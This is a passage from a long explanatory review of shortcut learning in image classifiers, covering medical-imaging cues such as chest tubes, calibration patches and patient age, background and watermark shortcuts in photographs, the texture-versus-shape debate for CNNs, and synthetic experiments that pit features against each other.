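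Contrast and sharpness are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The classifier scored 1.00 on COVIDx, but neither cue alone came close to separating the groups perfectly, so the classifier probably used other cues or combined several. Knowing that a cue exists in the data is useful before training, and a detective can show this, but it cannot show that a given classifier relies on the cue. It also finds only cues that somebody has thought of.

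The contrast detective also separated realistic computer-generated chest X-rays from real ones almost perfectly, so adding synthetic images to only one class would introduce a new shortcut.

### Traces of treatment and examination

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warned that even external testing can't guarantee that a network relies on signs of disease. The network could instead rely on traces of medical treatment, which may also appear in the external images. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air in the chest cavity, by inserting a tube to drain the air. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH images labelled with pneumothorax show such a tube, which is easier to see than the collapse itself.

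A network that detects chest tubes would do well at every hospital that uses them to treat pneumothorax. But in an emergency department, it could miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. A test on data from other hospitals would expose the problem only if it included X-rays taken before treatment.

An X-ray can also indicate how ill doctors thought the patient was, because they use portable scanners for people too ill to move, and portable images look different. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. The scanner often affects the whole image, while a small fracture or patch of pneumonia affects few pixels, which may be partly why networks learn scanner differences first. Zech and colleagues add that researchers usually shrink X-rays to about 224 by 224 pixels to suit existing CNNs, which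 can erase fine signs of disease and make the network rely more on other cues.

Surgeons may mark a suspicious mole with ink before removing it. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence from Winkler and colleagues (2019) that such markings can lower the performance of skin cancer classifiers. The 2021 study itself examines the coloured patches that some clinics place beside a lesion to calibrate the camera. In the images it used from a popular public archive, patches appeared in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

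Every lesion with a patch in this dataset is benign, but the absence of a patch only raises the chance of malignancy from 11% to 20%. A network that used patches alone would be a poor classifier, so the likely danger was that a network would use the lesion's appearance but still classify a suspicious lesion as benign if a patch was present.

Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a CNN already trained on everyday photographs. They froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers on skin images. They then replaced each patch in the benign test images with artificial skin generated by an inpainting model, which fills a gap to match its surroundings. They also inserted patches copied from benign images into 361 of the 492 malignant test images, excluding those where a patch would have covered part of the lesion.

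The network based its benign predictions partly on the patches. Inserting a patch into malignant images significantly increased the number that it misdiagnosed as benign. The ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it came from the same archive and contained no malignant image with a patch. Since the convolutional layers were frozen, the network must already have had filters that responded to the patches, and training only had to give those responses weight.

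Changing the image and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a heat map, as long as the edit doesn't disturb the network. A grey box over part of the image can disturb it, because the training images contained no such boxes. Nauta and colleagues therefore also inpainted random areas of images without patches, to check how much the artificial skin alone changed the predictions.

### Age, sex and diet

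Some shortcuts come from the patient's body rather than the equipment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and found that a DenseNet-121 could recognize a patient's sex from one chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96 and tell older patients from younger ones with an AUC of at least 0.90. They then trained the network to diagnose heart failure on data in which they had deliberately linked heart failure to being 63 or older. On test patients without that link, its AUC was 0.66. The same kind of network trained a different way reached 0.84, so the images did contain better evidence of heart failure than the patient's age.

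Age isn't always a shortcut. Older people have a higher risk of many diseases, and as Jabbour and colleagues point out, a correlation that holds across populations can improve a diagnosis. The problem in their experiment was a correlation that existed only in the training data.

Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays to predict whether people abstained from beer and refried beans. People who avoid beer may differ from others in age, sex, weight or place of residence, and a network could pick up signs of these differences. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. According to InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the cues included differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead.

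The 2026 article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the accuracy of predicting who eats refried beans "moderate", and adds that CNNs can find chance associations even in random numbers. But chance associations don't help with new patients, so a network that predicts diet in patients it hasn't seen must be using a real regularity, even if nobody can name it. This is more worrying for a medical researcher than a chance association, because the usual test on held-out patients would confirm the finding. If the outcome were more plausible than bean-eating, such as future knee pain, researchers could easily mistake the same result for a discovery.

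Researchers can measure how much a network depends on a known characteristic by using a test set balanced for that characteristic. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) trained a CNN to detect HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were older on average (51 against 45). They then tested the network on age-matched patients and healthy people, so that age no longer helped it tell the groups apart.

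The HIV-detection network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people, fell only from 71.6% to 68.4%. But this small drop hid a large difference between age groups, as the network detected 65.7% of the older patients with HIV and just 36.3% of the younger ones. A network that predicted sex from adolescents' brain scans failed in the same way. Girls in the training data were further into puberty than boys, and the network recognized 90% of the girls in later puberty but 68% of those in early puberty.

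Zhao and colleagues also showed that the HIV network's internal features could be used to predict a healthy person's age (with a correlation of 0.95). This is weak evidence of a shortcut on its own, because HIV can speed up brain ageing and a good detector might need to represent age. The network's failure on young patients is better evidence that it used age as a substitute for the disease. However, a test set can be balanced only for characteristics that the hospital has recorded, such as age.

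### Covering the relevant anatomy

Masking lets researchers test for shortcuts without guessing the cue, because they only have to know which part of the image a doctor would need and remove it. In *Mask of Truth*, Théo Sourget and colleagues applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from Chákṣu, a glaucoma dataset. They trained separate DenseNet-121 networks on full images, on images without the lungs (or without the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye), and on images showing only those parts. They masked each region in two ways, along its outline and along a rectangle around it.

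On PadChest, networks trained on images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions. The lowest was for pneumonia, for which a simple statistical model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60. The network trained on full images performed better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. For three of the conditions, its score on the lungs alone was near or below chance.

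Real signs of disease outside the masked area explain part of this result. An enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the outline. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images under the different masks. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart. The networks were therefore mostly using information that this resident could not see.

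The two kinds of masking experiment support different conclusions. Training a network on images without lungs shows that the rest of the image contains information about the label, but a network trained on full images might ignore that information. Testing the full-image network on masked images gives better evidence of what it uses, although its score could fall just because lungs on a black background look unfamiliar. The strongest result is that the full-image network still performed well when the lungs were masked out, since unfamiliarity can't explain a score that stayed high.

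Much of what the networks had learned applied only to PadChest. On American X-rays from another dataset, the networks trained without the rectangle around the lungs scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The full-image network scored higher but still poorly, from 0.56 for pneumothorax to 0.72 for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs.

Judged by their scores, the glaucoma networks relied on the optic disc area, as a doctor would hope, and not on a shortcut. They scored 0.68 on full images and 0.78 on the disc alone, but only 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 without the rectangle around it.

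A further test made that doubtful. Doctors check for glaucoma by judging how much of the disc is filled by the pale cup at its centre, and the size of the disc alone isn't a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of images, the network trained on discs separated the groups perfectly, so it was highly sensitive to size. Masking couldn't reveal this, because a mask that keeps the disc also keeps its size. The test doesn't prove that the network used disc size in unaltered photographs, since widening the mask also exposes some of the surrounding tissue. If the network did use disc size, it could do worse for people underrepresented in the training data, because disc size varies between populations. According to the paper, doctors tend to make the same mistake and judge large discs as diseased.

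Heat maps can suggest which parts of an image affected a classifier's score, but not which features of those parts it used. The researchers used SHAP, a method that covers parts of an image in many combinations and estimates how much each part contributes to the score. In a glaucoma photograph, SHAP highlighted the optic disc, which a doctor would find reassuring, but it couldn't show whether the network was measuring the cup or the size of the disc. It also highlighted the edge of the photograph, where the three cameras used for the dataset leave different borders and text.

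Heat maps are most useful for cues with a definite location and an obvious meaning. In one chest X-ray, SHAP highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Heat maps are much less useful for a scanner's noise pattern, which is spread over the whole image. On X-rays without the relevant region, SHAP highlighted areas near the edges that had no apparent significance. A heat map highlights something for any prediction, even a meaningless one, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* mentions that the refried-beans network also came with heat maps.

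### Instruments and lighting in surgical video

In *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026) in Toronto found a shortcut that testing at another hospital would probably not reveal. They studied a system for keyhole gallbladder removal that marks each part of the camera image as safe to cut, dangerous to cut, or background. Their 2,627 training and test images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, so no single hospital's practices could dominate the data.

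But surgeons usually hold their instruments and point the light where it is safe to cut, so a network can find the safe zone by finding the instrument. The network here was SegFormer, a transformer rather than a CNN, though in the team's earlier work it performed about as well as U-Net, a standard CNN for this kind of task. The cue comes from the data, and nothing suggests that a CNN would be immune to it.

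The researchers had at most ten labelled frames per operation, too far apart in the video to compare the network's accuracy just before and after an instrument moved, so they measured the consistency of its predictions instead. In 23 short clips, they selected pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. If the instruments did not affect the predictions, the network would mark the same zones in both frames. The overlap between the two sets of zones, scored from 0 to 1, had clip averages from 0.67 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.87. In some pairs, the instrument's presence enlarged the predicted safe zone. The researchers also artificially brightened parts of the image. When the extra light fell inside the predicted safe zone, the network relabelled as safe about 5% of the area it had marked as dangerous.

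A network can be consistently wrong, but measuring its consistency exposes a dependence that a test set can't, because the test images contain the same correlation as the training images. Protserov and colleagues point out that the bias improves a network's score on such a test, even if the images come from another institution. The correlation would weaken only with less skilled surgeons, who may hold an instrument over the wrong tissue. The system could help these surgeons most, but it might mark the place where they are about to cut as safe. The researchers expect this but haven't yet tested the system with inexperienced surgeons.

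### How far these systems had reached patients

Researchers built most of the networks described here to study shortcut learning rather than to treat patients. Zech and colleagues reproduced a published pneumonia detector, and Nauta and colleagues chose a standard network so that their results would apply widely. The COVID-19 classifiers were meant for practical use but seem to have been used little. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reports evidence that several hospitals deployed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals feared liability.

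A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading X-rays and scans. The 2025 paper *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites that review and gives shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack. According to *RoentMod*, clinical adoption of chest X-ray networks was still slow in 2026, partly because the networks generalize poorly.

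Other medical AI has become standard in certain applications as US regulators have approved more devices, according to *Mask of Truth*. Audits of research networks can't establish how many of those products depend on shortcuts. Of the systems discussed here, the surgical one has come closest to use with patients, since the Toronto group had already deployed an optimized version of its earlier model when it published its findings on instruments and lighting.

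## Backgrounds, watermarks and texture in classifiers of everyday photographs

The best-known stories about shortcuts involve ordinary photographs. People often mention them together, although some are based on careful measurements and others hardly count as evidence.

### The famous examples

According to one story, a neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs was actually recognizing the weather, because the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days. The story has no traceable source. Geirhos and colleagues call it the "tank legend" in their 2020 overview of shortcut learning.

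In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. They had deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the fault when they read an explanation of its predictions. The example shows that a classifier can learn to detect snow, but not that one is likely to do so unless someone arranges it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still lists it alongside faults that arose by accident.

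The 2020 overview introduces the subject of backgrounds with the cow on the beach, an example from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They ran three photographs through a commercial labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, "cow" was among the top labels, with 99% confidence. For two photographs of cows by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though "mammal" appeared for one of them. Three photographs are too few to show how common the problem is.

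The watermark on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 was a real accident, but people often attribute the resulting shortcut to the wrong kind of model. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse photographs have a copyright notice near the bottom left corner, which the benchmark's organizers and users overlooked for years. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a CNN with a Fisher-vector classifier on these photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier is an older design that computes hand-designed descriptions of small patches, summarizes them over eight areas of the image, and feeds the result to a linear classifier.

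The researchers worked backwards from each classifier's score, dividing it among the pixels of the image. The resulting heat map was brightest on the watermark for the Fisher-vector classifier and on the horse and rider for the CNN. When the researchers removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added it to a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labeled the photograph "horse". Removing the watermark hardly affected the CNN. The two classifiers had nearly the same average precision for horses on the benchmark (80.5% and 81.6%), so this difference could not be seen from their scores.

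The CNN had a different fault. It had learned to treat smooth blue bands at the top and bottom of an image as evidence of an aeroplane. The CNN needed square images, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels, which produced these bands when the photograph showed an aeroplane in flight. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered the CNN's aeroplane score, and filling it with plain sky blue raised that score for photographs of other things. The CNN still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself. The researchers missed the fault when they inspected heat maps one by one, and found it only after a program grouped similar heat maps.

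These results don't show that CNNs are immune to watermarks. The CNN had trained on ImageNet, whose thousand classes include zebras and a type of horse, so it had good horse features before it encountered a watermark. The Fisher-vector classifier had no such pretraining, and because it summarized each area of the image separately, it could easily use a mark that always appeared in the same corner.

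*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a convolutional network to treat PASCAL horse photographs as anomalies and ImageNet photographs as normal. The network's heat maps highlighted watermarks, and it also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences. The horses did not get the highest scores. As with the pooled COVID-19 X-rays, each class came from a different collection.

### Animals at unfamiliar locations

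Beery and colleagues' main experiment is much better evidence than their cow examples. It used pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which take a picture when they detect movement or heat. The background therefore hardly changes between pictures from the same camera, and no photographer chooses the scene. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 kinds of animal.

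The researchers took an Inception network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 images from ten of the locations. They tested it on images the same cameras had taken on other days, and on images from nine new locations. The table gives the error rates on images that contain an animal.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
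| Rectangle around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The error rate on whole images more than doubled at new locations. The classifier could have used location as a shortcut, because each location had its own mix of species, much as each hospital in the pneumonia study had its own rate of disease. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so the researchers doubt that a change in the animals explains the increase in errors.

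Cropping the images to the animal reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the network had been using the background. But the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. Cropping also makes the animal larger in the input, which helps at every location, and the cropped rectangle still contains some background. The cameras also differ in type, angle and lighting. The experiment measures how badly a classifier can transfer to a new place, but not how much of the loss comes from a background shortcut. Researchers still use the images to study transfer. *WildIng* (2026), for example, combines them with camera-trap images from the African savanna to test a model across continents.

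### Objects on swapped backgrounds

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change the background without changing the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. They used a program to cut out each object along its outline, then pasted it onto a background from another photograph.

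Pasting also introduces flaws, such as rough edges and traces of the old background. The researchers therefore made two versions of each test image, one with a background from the object's own class and one with a background from a random class. Both versions contain the same kinds of flaw, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among five networks trained on all of ImageNet and five trained on only the nine groups.

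| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0–96.8% | 86.7–97.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 69.7–85.4% | 76.2–91.0% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 56.1–77.6% | 54.2–78.0% |
| Background alone | 11.9–20.7% | 41.5–45.7% |

Compared with backgrounds from the same class, random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points in the first set of networks and by 13 to 22 points in the second. Without this comparison, the effect would have looked far larger, because pasting alone lowered every network's accuracy by at least 6 points, and one network's by 21.

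The networks trained on the nine groups scored well above the 11% that guessing would give on the background alone, so they had learned a good deal about scenery. But some of their score may come from the size of the missing object, because the researchers had covered each object with a rectangle of repeated background, and the rectangle's outline can remain visible. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen scenery, still scored about 23% on background-only images.

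The paper's more dramatic figures are often quoted but need some care. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case that requires searching through many backgrounds, and no single insect background fooled the network on more than 52% of other objects. The researchers also report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted images that the network recognized in their original form but misclassified when the object was pasted onto a random background. The pasting itself must cause some of these failures, so 35% is probably too high.

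Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than a network trained on the original photographs, so the objects contained information that the ordinary network had not used. But the network trained on random backgrounds did worse on the original photographs, where the background helps identify the object. People also use backgrounds to recognize objects, especially when an object is blurred or distorted.

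Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, yet they tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. This suggests that progress on the benchmark didn't come only from better use of scenery. It is less clear why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence on backgrounds so much. The researchers suspected that the finer classes were responsible, since telling dog breeds apart requires attention to the dog. But splitting the nine groups into 144 classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more photographs of the same classes hardly changed it.

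### Cue conflict: cat-shaped elephant skin

Texture, unlike a watermark or background, is part of the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* whether CNNs recognize a cat by its shape or by its fur. They use "texture" to mean a pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region, and "shape" to mean the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

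The researchers first tested the networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks recognized these images much less often than people did. This could mean that they relied on texture, but a network trained on photographs may also fail on a drawing simply because its training data included none. The researchers therefore made *cue-conflict* images, in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another.

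They used style transfer to combine two images, such as a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image while a CNN processes it. It brings the responses of the CNN's deeper layers closer to those for the cat, which preserves the arrangement of the contours. It also measures how strongly pairs of filters respond together, averaged over the whole image, and brings these values closer to those for the elephant skin, which reproduces the texture but not its layout. The result looks like a cat made of elephant skin.

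The researchers made 1,280 of these images from 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right answer. The researchers computed

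$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}} .$$

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The formula leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. These were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognize. A shape bias of 22.1% therefore means that ResNet-50 chose the texture in 78% of the cases where it chose one of the two. It chose the texture for less than 78% of all 1,280 images.

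To test whether the architecture caused the preference for texture, the researchers gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. This couldn't have come just from learning the flaws of one style-transfer method, because the researchers used different methods for the training images and the cue-conflict images. They concluded that the preference for texture comes from the ImageNet photographs, not the architecture.

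The network trained on stylized images also recognized ordinary photographs fairly well. Its five highest-scoring answers included the correct class for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The second network's top-five accuracy on stylized images was only 16.4%, so learning shape carried over to the other kind of image much better than ordinary training did.

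Training on both ordinary and stylized images improved accuracy on 13 of 15 types of corruption, such as noise and fog. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such gains to the use of shape, but this is doubtful. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cite later work suggesting that stylized images made networks more robust regardless of any change in shape bias. They also cite evidence that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalizes.

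Training can change a network's preference for texture without any repainting of the images. According to Burgert and colleagues, a 2020 study by Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that texture bias arises mainly from the training objective and from augmentation, the random alterations that programmers apply to training images. The study found that both matter more than architecture. Blurring, for example, removes fine texture from some training images, so a network must use something else to classify them. Burgert and colleagues also list cropping among the alterations that increase shape bias, but this seems unlikely for tight crops, which keep an animal's fur and cut off its outline.

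### How much local patches give

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, training is unlikely to make a network learn anything else. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge tested whether it is enough using BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can't combine information across distant parts of an image. A BagNet finds evidence for each class in small patches and adds it up, ignoring where the patches are. It can detect an eye and a patch of fur, but not whether the eye is in the right place.

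Geirhos and colleagues report the following scores for BagNets and an ordinary ResNet-50. They tested each network on the kind of image it had trained on, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among its five highest-ranked classes.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 by 9 pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17 by 17 pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
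| BagNet, 33 by 33 pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50, no limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The smallest patches each cover less than 0.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, yet using only these patches gives three quarters of the full network's score on a task with a thousand classes. On stylized images the small patches are nearly useless, so the repainting removed most of the local information.

Like the networks trained on X-rays without lungs, BagNets show what information a network can use to classify the images, but not what information an ordinary CNN does use. They also don't separate texture from small pieces of shape. A patch of 33 by 33 pixels can contain a beak or the rim of a wheel, and a network that recognizes beaks isn't relying on texture in the usual sense.

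### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues think that the cue-conflict images exaggerate the role of texture because the images don't isolate it. Style transfer also copies colours and pieces of contour, and some of the source pictures for the textures showed repeated whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this and counted a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture". A network that answers "bottle" may therefore be responding to the shape of the small bottles.

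Another objection is that cue-conflict images contain more of the texture cue than the shape cue. Style transfer ignores position, so it spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, while the shape appears only once. CNNs add up evidence from all positions, which gives the texture an advantage it wouldn't have in a normal photograph. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested this by making the background of the cue-conflict images white and then gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the strength of the background. It also rose with the size of the object, since enlarging an object adds more surface than outline. The figure of 78% therefore depends partly on how the researchers composed the images, as well as on the network.

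The last objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

These objections weaken the test less than they may seem to. People saw the same images, with texture all over the background, and still chose the shape category 96% of the time. Too much texture may explain why the networks' figures are so high, but it can't fully explain why networks and people differ. The icons can't have affected the networks. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images chose the shape category 81% of the time on the same test, so the images contain enough shape information for a CNN to use. The colour and contour in the textures are a more serious problem, because they make it unclear which cue the networks relied on.

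### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose to remove a cue instead and measure how much accuracy is left. They selected 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, 800 in all, and altered them in four ways:

- To remove texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
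- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the photographs after a brief view. They chose from written category names instead of icons, which avoids the third objection. Each person saw only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The basic ResNet-50 was trained with only random cropping and mirroring. The newer recipe trains the same architecture for longer and with more varied augmentation. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are more recent CNN designs, and CLIP is a transformer trained on images with captions.

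| Observer | No texture | No global shape | No local shape | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The newer training recipe raised the 28% to 62% in the same architecture, so the weakness must come largely from training. But a newer recipe isn't always enough, since EfficientNet kept only 24% without local shape.

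The table's comparison between texture and shape is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a photograph (0.52, where 1 is the original), while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape (0.18). A network that relied equally on both would lose more accuracy from the shuffling. However, the researchers found similar patterns when they repeated some of their other tests with a blur that removes more texture.

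Shuffling also creates hard edges between the tiles. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines onto intact photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and real shuffling reduced it to 0.07. The lines could therefore account for nearly half of the drop. They had little effect on ConvNeXtV2, which scored 0.91 with the lines and 0.35 with the shuffled tiles. The newer networks may do better partly because they tolerate unnatural edges. The newer ResNet-50 training recipe, for instance, erases patches of images or replaces them with patches from other images, which helps prepare the network for shuffled tiles.

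The scoring rule also matters. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas people just had to pick that category. When the researchers accepted a network's highest-scoring category instead, the basic ResNet-50's accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2 reached 75%, about the same as people. The second rule seems fairer for comparing networks with people.

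The photographs were also easy to classify. The researchers had mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence, and 16 categories are much easier to tell apart than a thousand. When they tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the 38% loss without texture means that the network also relied on texture a good deal. This makes sense, because an outline may be enough to recognize a dog but not to tell similar breeds apart.

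### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict and suppression tests can give different results for the same network, and both can be correct. Suppose a network adds up points for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. A cat's fur is worth 3 points for "cat" and its shape is worth 2. If someone replaces the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network classifies the image as an elephant. If someone smooths the fur away instead, "cat" still gets 2 points and the network classifies the image correctly. The network therefore has a shape bias of zero on the cue-conflict test, but removing texture doesn't reduce its accuracy on the suppression test.

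Cue conflict measures *preference*, or which cue the network follows when two cues indicate different classes, while suppression measures *reliance*, or how much accuracy depends on a cue being present. Which one matters depends on how the network might fail. A hospital that stops using metal tokens removes a cue, while one that uses another hospital's token creates a conflict. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for both by deleting the watermark from an image of a horse and adding it to an image of a car.

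The 2018 result on texture preference holds for the networks and images that Geirhos and colleagues tested, as long as "texture" includes colour and small pieces of contour. Burgert and colleagues are right that a CNN doesn't need texture to recognize most ordinary objects. But their figures show that the basic ResNet-50 relied on it more than people did, since the network lost 20% of its accuracy when the images were smoothed, while people lost only 2%. The title of the 2025 paper is therefore too strong if it is read to mean that CNNs treat texture as people do.

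The two teams also agree on more than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with *global* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 did keep 83% of its accuracy when the nine large tiles were out of order. People kept 97%, so they hardly needed the overall arrangement for these photographs either. The teams disagree about what the network uses within a small region. It probably uses more than a collection of tiny patches. A BagNet scores highly with its patches in any order, and even the largest of them are slightly smaller than the tiles in the 6 by 6 grid. If the basic ResNet-50 worked the same way, shuffling those tiles should have reduced its accuracy much less. It seems to depend on structures wider than a single tile, although the artificial edges make it hard to say how much.

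Networks also rely on different features for different kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and satellite images and repeated the suppression tests. The medical networks depended more on colour than the networks for everyday photographs, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The satellite networks depended most on texture, which suits a task whose classes include fields and residential areas.

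Whether a preference for texture counts as a shortcut depends on the intended rule. A copyright notice on a photograph of a horse has nothing to do with the horse, but skin is part of an elephant, and a zoologist would also use it to identify the animal in a close-up. Texture becomes a shortcut when the network is meant to recognize a cat in a drawing, or under a coat of paint, but could classify the training photographs without learning to do so.

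## Experiments that plant two competing features in the data

A cat's fur and its outline differ in size, in how well they predict the label and in how easily a network can recognize them. Nobody can change one of these properties in a photograph without disturbing the others, but researchers who generate their own data can set each one separately. If two features predict the label equally well and networks still favour one, predictive power can't be the reason. Researchers can also make the favoured feature the worse predictor and check whether networks keep using it.

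### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images of single objects. Each object had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and appeared at a random position and angle. They trained two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and used *decoding* to find out which features the networks represented. To decode texture, for instance, they froze a network, recorded the responses of one of its upper layers, and trained a linear classifier to predict the texture from those responses. If the classifier is accurate, one more layer could extract the texture from those responses, though the network itself may not use it.

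Colour, shape and texture could all be decoded from untrained networks, whose weights are random. Colour was the easiest to decode and texture the hardest. This is possible because even a random filter responds differently to red and to blue.

The researchers then made two features perfect predictors of the label, for instance by giving every triangle one colour and every trapezoid another. Each trained network represented one feature much better than the other. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The less well represented feature was sometimes harder to decode from AlexNet after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

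The networks' order of preference for the three features matched the order of how easily each could be decoded before training, so a network may favour features that its random initial weights already make easy to decode. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because there is only one ranking of three features, and two unrelated rankings of three items match one time in six. The ranking held in both architectures, but both are CNNs.

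### When the easier feature predicts less well

Hermann and Lampinen also built a dataset without images, in which an easy feature competed with a harder but often more predictive one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16. The other 16 contained the hard feature, which was based on XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. No weighted sum of the bits can compute XOR, so a network needs a hidden layer for it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's rate from 50% to 100%.

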